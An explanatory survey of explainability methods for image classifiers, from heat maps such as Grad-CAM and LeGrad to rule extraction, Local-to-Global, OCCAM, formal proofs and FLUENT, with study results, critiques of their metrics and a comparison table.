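A heat map gives each pixel or region of one picture a number for its contribution to the label. Grad-CAM, one of the best-known methods, uses the filters in a late layer of a convolutional network. Each filter k produces a grid of activations, A<sup>k</sup>. Grad-CAM calculates how much the class score would change if these activations rose slightly, and averages the result over the grid to get one weight, α<sub>k</sub>, per filter. The heat map is

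max(0, Σ<sub>k</sub> α<sub>k</sub>A<sup>k</sup>),

enlarged to the size of the picture. If a filter for yellow panels has a large positive weight for "school bus", the map is bright wherever there are yellow panels.

Methods that work backwards through the network need access to its internals. They are fast enough for real-time use, according to *Information-Theoretic Visual Explanation for Black-Box Classifiers* (2020). RISE needs only the class scores but is much slower. It hides random parts of the picture thousands of times, then rates each pixel by the average score of the versions in which that pixel stayed visible.

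A highlighted region in a heat map can be hard to interpret. Mirhaji, Krishnaswamy and colleagues (2026) point out in *Vocabulary Aligned Explanations for Computer Vision Models* that one region can contain several attributes. A highlight on the side of a bus might stand for the colour, the windows or the lettering. A heat map also can't express "¬red paint" (the absence of red paint), because a missing feature has no pixels to highlight.

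Stalder, Perraudin and colleagues (2022), in *What You See is What You Classify*, also train a second network on a frozen classifier, but theirs predicts masks instead of rules. For each class it outputs a mask with a value between 0 (hide) and 1 (show) for every pixel. During training, a program merges the masks of all classes present in the picture into one target mask and minimises

L = L<sub>class</sub> + λ<sub>e</sub>L<sub>entropy</sub> + λ<sub>a</sub>L<sub>area</sub> + λ<sub>s</sub>L<sub>smooth</sub>.

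L<sub>class</sub> is low if the classifier gives the correct labels when it receives only the visible part of the picture. L<sub>entropy</sub> is low if the classifier's output is uncertain when it receives only the hidden part. L<sub>area</sub> keeps the masks small, though not below a minimum size, and L<sub>smooth</sub> penalizes ragged edges. The λ values weight the four terms.

Training the second network requires gradients from the classifier but no hand-drawn outlines. Once trained, it produces the masks for every class in a single pass, without running the classifier. In one example, the mask for "train" included the tracks. Most training pictures of trains also show tracks, so the classifier had probably learned to use them, much as the wolf classifier used snow.

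These masks share a weakness with extracted rules, since each new mask is a prediction about the classifier rather than a measurement of it. L<sub>class</sub> also uses the true labels, so the masks may reveal little about the classifier's mistakes. Stalder and colleagues score their masks partly by how well they match object outlines. The train tracks would count as an error under that measure, even if the classifier relies on them.

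### Nine heat-map methods on one classifier

Tredowicz and colleagues compared the regions used in their *AtomEx* scorecards with heat maps from nine other methods on the same vision transformer. The test used 43 pictures of beagles and 49 of school buses, each with a box around the object. For each picture, the researchers kept only the brightest part of each heat map, covering the same area as AtomEx's regions, or about a quarter of the picture.

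Box precision is the share of this area that lies inside the box. For a second measure, the researchers replaced the area with the same pixels from a picture that the classifier rejects, and recorded how often the label changed. Pasting in anything at all can change a label, so they subtracted the rate for a patch of the same shape elsewhere in the picture. The result is the net change in percentage points. They also tested a plain disc in the centre of the picture:

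| Method | Beagle: box precision | Beagle: net change | School bus: box precision | School bus: net change |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| AtomEx | 95.0% | +70 | 94.7% | +70 |
| LeGrad | 98.3% | +72 | 96.5% | +74 |
| AttnLRP | 90.1% | +88 | 87.2% | +83 |
| ViT-CX | 95.1% | +51 | 86.2% | +48 |
| DAVE | 94.8% | +71 | 73.6% | +34 |
| Chefer's relevance | 92.7% | +71 | 82.5% | +43 |
| RISE | 90.6% | +42 | 74.8% | +22 |
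| Attention rollout | 82.5% | +15 | 69.8% | +3 |
| Integrated gradients | 77.5% | +50 | 64.3% | +37 |
| Grad-CAM | 74.7% | +14 | 64.1% | +9 |
| Centred disc | 95.7% | +24 | 81.6% | +6 |

LeGrad, a method designed for vision transformers, located both objects more precisely than AtomEx. AttnLRP traces the class score back through the layers to the pixels, and replacing the areas it found changed the label most often. The differences in net change between LeGrad and AtomEx are too small to mean much with so few pictures. Grad-CAM did badly, but it was running on a transformer, so its result is little evidence of how it performs on the convolutional networks it was designed for.

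High box precision can mean little when the boxes are large. The beagle boxes fill 72 per cent of the picture on average, so almost any region near the middle scores well, and the disc scores higher than AtomEx without using the classifier. But replacing the disc rarely changes the label. For school buses, whose boxes are smaller, AtomEx is 13 points more precise than the disc.

A region can be necessary for a label without being sufficient. When Tredowicz and colleagues pasted AtomEx's beagle regions into other pictures, the label changed only 12 percentage points more often than with the control patch, compared with 29 for LeGrad and 33 for the disc. For school buses, the difference was 45 points for AtomEx, 48 for LeGrad and 35 for the disc. AtomEx also performed poorly on valleys, where the evidence is spread over the whole scene. Replacing its regions there produced a net change of 16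 points, compared with 15 for the disc and 45 for AttnLRP.

AtomEx's regions remained stable when the researchers altered the pictures without changing the label, such as by adding noise or adjusting the brightness. They were more stable than those of Grad-CAM, integrated gradients and Chefer's relevance, and about as stable as LeGrad's.

LeGrad or AttnLRP is the better choice on this transformer for someone who only wants to know where the evidence is in a single picture. But neither method has regions that keep the same identity from picture to picture, so they can't supply the conditions for a class rule.

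### Local surrogates and local rules

LIME, the method that exposed the wolf classifier's use of snow, divides a picture into segments and creates many versions with random segments hidden. It then fits a linear formula to the classifier's scores, giving more weight to versions close to the original. The segments with the largest coefficients form the explanation. LIME works with any classifier that returns scores, but the formula can be wrong if the effect of hiding two segments together differs from the sum of their separate effects.

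In 2018, Ribeiro, Singh and Guestrin, who created LIME, published Anchors, which looks for a condition that is enough to keep the label the same. For a picture, the condition is a set of segments that must stay visible. Anchors replaces everything else with parts of other pictures and checks how often the label stays the same, adding segments until it does so in, for example, 95 per cent of the samples. The result reads like a rule, "these segments → school bus", but the segments have no names, and the 95 per cent applies only to the kind of replacement used.

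LORE, which Guidotti and colleagues also introduced in 2018, was designed for tables. It recombines and alters feature values to generate artificial neighbours of a case, some with the same label and some with a different one. It then fits a small decision tree to the classifier's answers, as TREPAN does, but around a single case. The branch that contains the case becomes its rule, and nearby branches with another label show what would have to change. For a loan applicant, the rule might be "income below 20,000 → refused", and a nearby branch would show the income at which the answer becomes "approved". To use LORE on photographs, an engineer would first have to turn them into concept scores, and then find pictures to match each artificial list of scores.

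All three methods are suited to explaining a single decision. They can capture local behaviour that a class rule misses, but explaining 1,000 pictures one by one doesn't produce a description of the class.

### Local-to-Global: the smallest sets of objects

Vasu, Raffa and Tadepalli (2026), in *Local-to-Global Logical Explanations for Deep Vision Models*, combine explanations of single pictures into rules for a class. Their method needs the classifier's scores on altered pictures and a named outline for every object in each picture, but it doesn't train a second network. The outlines can come from annotators or a segmentation model.

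Let x<sub>S</sub> be the picture x with everything blurred except the objects in the set S. The set is sufficient for class y if

f<sub>y</sub>(x<sub>S</sub>) ≥ 0.95 f<sub>y</sub>(x),

where f<sub>y</sub> is the classifier's score for the class. It is minimal if no smaller set inside it is also sufficient. A picture can have several minimal sets. Joined by OR, they form a DNF without any NOTs.

Testing every set is impractical, because 20 objects form about a million sets. The program therefore starts with a fully blurred picture and reveals each object on its own. Any set that preserves at least 95 per cent of the score goes on the list of sufficient sets. The program keeps the three highest-scoring sets that fall short and tries adding each remaining object to them. Suppose a bed alone preserves 90 per cent of a bedroom's score and a wall alone 60 per cent. Neither is sufficient, but together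 they might preserve 97 per cent. With 20 objects, the first three rounds need at most 20 + 3 × 19 + 3 × 18 = 131 altered pictures. At the end, the program deletes any set that contains a smaller sufficient one.

To explain a class, the program picks the set that is minimal for the largest number of pictures, removes those pictures, and repeats until every picture has an explanation. This doesn't always give the shortest list, but the excess grows only with the logarithm of the number of pictures.

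The same set can be sufficient for different classes in different pictures, so Vasu and colleagues also build an ordered list of sets that covers all classes. At each step, the program adds the set that causes the fewest errors among the remaining pictures. If sets tie, it adds the one that covers more pictures. A new picture gets the class of the first entry it matches, or a default class if it matches none.

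The researchers tested the method on ten types of scene from ADE20K and on objects with labelled parts from Pascal-Parts. The classifiers were a convolutional network, VGG-19, and a vision transformer, ViT-B, with an average accuracy of about 90 per cent:

| Data | Classifier | Agreement of the ordered list with the classifier | Share of score left without the listed objects | Share of score left with one minimal set alone |
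|---|---|---|---|---|
| ADE20K | VGG-19 | 73.5% | 11% | 99% |
| ADE20K | ViT-B | 75.7% | 31% | 103% |
| Pascal-Parts | VGG-19 | 50.3% | 22% | 96% |
| Pascal-Parts | ViT-B | 53.5% | 34% | 96% |

The last column is close to 100 per cent almost by design, since the program accepts a set only if it preserves 95 per cent of the score. The column before it is more informative, because it shows how much of the score remained after the listed objects were removed. Most of the score was lost, but the transformer kept about a third, so it was also using evidence that the explanations leave out. The transformer's 103 per cent in the last column means that it scored higher on average with some objects hidden. The search is therefore not certain to find all minimal sets for the transformer, since that guarantee requires that revealing more objects never lowers the score.

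For two classes, "street" and "bedroom", about 20 sets covered some 85 per cent of new pictures that the classifier assigns to the class. Coverage doesn't count pictures of other classes that match the same sets, so it can be high even when a rule is far too broad. Vasu and colleagues also say the ordered list for ViT-B on ADE20K explains about 85 per cent of the classifier's behaviour, because they divide its score of 75.7 per cent by the classifier's accuracy of 90 per cent. But they define the 75.7 per cent as agreement with the classifier's decisions, so it already measures fidelity and shouldn't be divided by accuracy.

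The explanation for "bedroom" begins:

bed (26%) ∨ (wall ∧ bed) (25%) ∨ (wall ∧ background) (7%) ∨ (wall ∧ sofa) (5%) ∨ wall (4%) ∨ (wall ∧ floor ∧ bed) (3%).

In ordinary logic this simplifies to "bed ∨ wall", which would make nearly every room a bedroom. Vasu and colleagues explain that their formula instead means that the bed alone was enough in 26 per cent of the pictures, and that the classifier needed the wall as well in another 25 per cent. This is useful information about the classifier's reasons, and it comes from experiments on the pictures instead of mere agreement with the classifier's decisions. But a reader with a new picture of a bed can't tell which of the two cases applies, so the formula summarizes past decisions more than it predicts new ones. A rule from a second network is more suitable for prediction, provided it passes a test on similar classes.

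### OCCAM: removing one concept at a time

Russo, Giordano and colleagues (2026), in *OCCAM*, need neither outlines nor a fixed list of concepts. A language model that accepts images names the concepts in a picture, a segmentation model locates each one, and a third model paints over it with a plausible background. The program then records the drop in the classifier's confidence,

s = f(original picture) − f(picture without the concept).

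In an example with a macaw, the classifier's confidence starts at 45 per cent. Removing the beak does not change it, removing the feathers lowers it to 14 per cent, and removing the "macaw" lowers it to almost zero, because that edit deletes the whole bird. Names such as "parrot" and "tropical bird" cover much the same pixels, so a list of the most influential concepts can consist largely of synonyms for the class.

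Russo and colleagues compared OCCAM with CE-FAM, which finds concepts from a network's internal activations. On 15,380 pictures per classifier, removing an OCCAM concept lowered confidence by an average of 47 to 52 per cent of its original value, compared with 44 to 49 per cent for CE-FAM. For the most influential concept in each picture, the drop was 94 to 96 per cent against 84 to 88 per cent. These comparisons don't adjust for the size of the removed area, and removing more of a picture will usually lower confidence further. Removing a control patch of the same shape, as in the AtomEx comparison, would help to separate the effect of the concept from the effect of the area's size.

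In another test, the researchers removed up to three influential concepts from pictures labelled by CLIP and similar models. The models' accuracy was 64 to 78 per cent before any removal, 22 to 29 per cent after one, and 7 to 14 per cent after three. SigLIP was the most accurate at every stage and kept the largest share of its original accuracy, so its decisions may depend on a wider range of evidence.

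OCCAM tests whether a concept is necessary for the classifier's decision, while Local-to-Global tests whether a set of concepts is sufficient. The difference matters when a picture contains more evidence than the classifier needs. If a bus satisfies both alternatives in the invented school bus rule, OCCAM would report little effect for each concept, but Local-to-Global would list both combinations.

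OCCAM describes a class by storing the results for many pictures in an ontology, which a language model queries to write a prose report. Thirty people rated such reports for five classes at 4.70 out of 5 on average, compared with 4.55 when the language model received the same results as plain text. The difference is small, and the ratings don't measure whether readers could predict the classifier's answers. OCCAM seems most useful before an engineer trains a second network, for discovering concepts that nobody thought to list, such as snow.

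### Proofs that cover a region of inputs

All these methods draw conclusions from a limited number of inputs. Marques-Silva (2022), in *Logic-Based Explainability in Machine Learning*, objects that their explanations can be logically unsound, and mentions one that was consistent with both an approved and a declined loan application. Formal methods avoid this by proving that the classifier gives the same label to every input that meets a condition.

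Labbaf, Kolárik and colleagues (2025), in *Space Explanations of Neural Network Classification*, define an explanation of class c as a formula φ such that

for every possible input x: φ(x) → the network labels x as c.

To find one, a program translates the network into a large formula, with a case distinction for every ReLU, and adds the statement "the label is not c". It then sets the inputs to the values of a picture that the network labels c. A program called a solver proves that these statements contradict each other, and Craig interpolation extracts a more general condition from the proof. The picture satisfies this condition, many other inputs may too, and every input that does must have label c.

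The invented ReLU network from the account of training shows what a proof adds. Its explanation for a plain school bus was "wheels ∧ yellow panels", which failed on a bus with red paint because the paint activated another unit. A formal explanation could be

4·wheels + 2·yellow panels ≥ 3 and red paint ≤ 1/3.

The condition on red paint keeps the other unit inactive, and every list of scores that meets both conditions makes the network answer "yes".

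The largest network in the 2025 study classified handwritten digits, with 784 inputs and one hidden layer of 200 units. An explanation took about ten seconds to compute and typically contained 209 inequalities, although one version of the method produced more than 67,000. Attempts to shorten the formulas for digits timed out. On a much smaller network for heart-attack risk, the most thorough simplification reduced an average of 51 inequalities to about four, but took 17 seconds instead of a fraction of a second.

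*Neuron Activation-based Computation of Logical Explanations for Deep Neural Networks* describes a faster method, which fixes some or all of the hidden units in the state, active or inactive, that they have for the given picture. It adds these states to the explanation as conditions, like the limit on red paint above, so the proof remains valid for the original network. The researchers tested fully connected networks with up to 14 layers of 50 units on digits, small colour photographs and traffic signs, with a limit of 10 or 15 minutes per explanation. The earlier method always ran out of time by the fourth layer. The new versions got much further, but some also ran out of time on the deeper networks.

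The largest of these networks has about 190,000 weights, compared with AlexNet's 62 million parameters. The approach covers convolutional networks in theory, but the researchers left experiments on them for later. The formulas can take up megabytes and their conditions concern pixels, so people need further tools to understand them. One tool shows how far each pixel of a digit can darken before the guarantee no longer holds.

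Formal methods are the right choice when a single counterexample would be unacceptable and the network is small enough. They could also complement a second network f, which is often small and takes scores for named concepts as inputs. A solver might prove that a rule matches f for every combination of scores, including those that no picture produces. This would not prove that f matches the image classifier.

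### FLUENT: choosing an expert's rule

Sometimes a user mainly wants to understand why a label is right. FLUENT, a framework from Mirhaji and colleagues, starts from rules written by experts, not learned from the classifier. For instance, a green metallic sweat bee has a green head and thorax and pollen on its hind legs, but no fuzzy body and no dense hair on its hind legs. FLUENT picks the rule that best fits the predicted label and the outputs of separate concept detectors, taking into account how often each is wrong.

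The score of a rule is

P(predicted label | the rule's class) × Σ Π P(detector's answer | true state) · P(true state),

where the product runs over the concepts in the rule and the sum over all combinations of true states that satisfy it. Suppose there are only two rules, "green → sweat bee" and "¬green → bumble bee", and half of all bees are green. The classifier predicts "sweat bee" for 90 per cent of sweat bees and 5 per cent of bumble bees. The detector misses green in 20 per cent of green bees, and correctly answers "not green" for 90 per cent of the others. If the classifier now predicts "sweat bee" and the detector answers "not green", the scores are

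- "green → sweat bee": 0.9 × 0.2 × 0.5 = 0.09;
- "¬green → bumble bee": 0.05 × 0.9 × 0.5 = 0.0225.

FLUENT would choose the sweat bee rule with 80 per cent confidence, although its detector for green found none. It would then highlight the part of the picture that most affects that detector. For concepts the rule excludes, such as a fuzzy body, it shows a similar picture that has them.

In tests with 12 pretrained networks, the chosen rule matched the expected one in 43.8 to 98.2 per cent of 600 bee photographs. The rule's class was less accurate than the classifier's label for every network, by 1.5 to 21.8 percentage points. One classifier was right 99.7 per cent of the time, while its rules were right 85.8 per cent of the time, with an average confidence of 97 per cent. The true results may be worse, because the researchers estimated the error rates from a set that included all the test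 pictures.

On artificial pictures with six rules for three classes, by contrast, the chosen rule was more accurate than weak classifiers. One classifier was right only 39.0 per cent of the time, while the class of the chosen rule was right 85.3 per cent of the time. This helps to identify pictures, but a rule that differs from the classifier so often can't explain its decisions. Mirhaji and colleagues state that the chosen rule does not reconstruct the classifier's internal decision process. FLUENT is a reasonable choice for teaching a beginner to recognise bees, but it is unsuitable for finding out whether a classifier uses the flowers in the background, since no expert would write a rule about them.

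### Which method to choose

None of these studies compares rules from a second network with Local-to-Global, OCCAM or formal explanations on the same classifier, so the choice depends mainly on what the engineer wants to know and what they can access. An engineer could also combine the methods by using OCCAM to find candidate concepts, training a second network on them, and checking the extracted rule with edited pictures.

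| Method | Output | Access to the classifier | Guarantee | Main cost | Better choice for |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Second network with rules | Logic rule for a class | Answers on many pictures | None beyond the tested pictures | Concept scores and one training run | Predicting and reviewing decisions across a class |
| Grad-CAM, LeGrad, AttnLRP | Heat map of one picture | Internals | None | Very little computing | Locating evidence quickly |
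| RISE | Heat map of one picture | Scores | None | Thousands of queries per picture | Locating evidence without internal access |
| Mask-predicting network | One mask per class for each picture | Gradients, during training only | None | One training run | Producing masks for very many pictures |
| LIME | Weights for parts of one picture | Scores | None | Many queries per picture | A first look at a single decision |
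| Anchors | Parts that are enough for one label | Labels | Statistical, for the sampled variations only | Many queries per picture | Finding what holds one label in place |
| LORE | Rule for one case, with changes that would reverse it | Labels | None | Many queries per case | Decisions based on tables, such as loans |
| Local-to-Global | Minimal sets of objects, combined by class | Scores | Each set keeps 95% of the score on the pictures it came from | Object outlines and many queries | Finding several sufficient reasons for a label |
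| OCCAM | Drop in confidence for each concept | Scores | None beyond the measured effect of each edit | Three large models, and one query per concept | Discovering unexpected concepts |
| Formal explanations | Region of inputs with a fixed label | All weights | Proof for every input in the region | Seconds to minutes per picture, small networks only | Cases where one counterexample is too many |
| FLUENT | An expert's rule that fits the label | Labels, plus features for the concept detectors | None about the classifier's reasons | Expert rules and labelled concepts | Teaching people to recognise a class |
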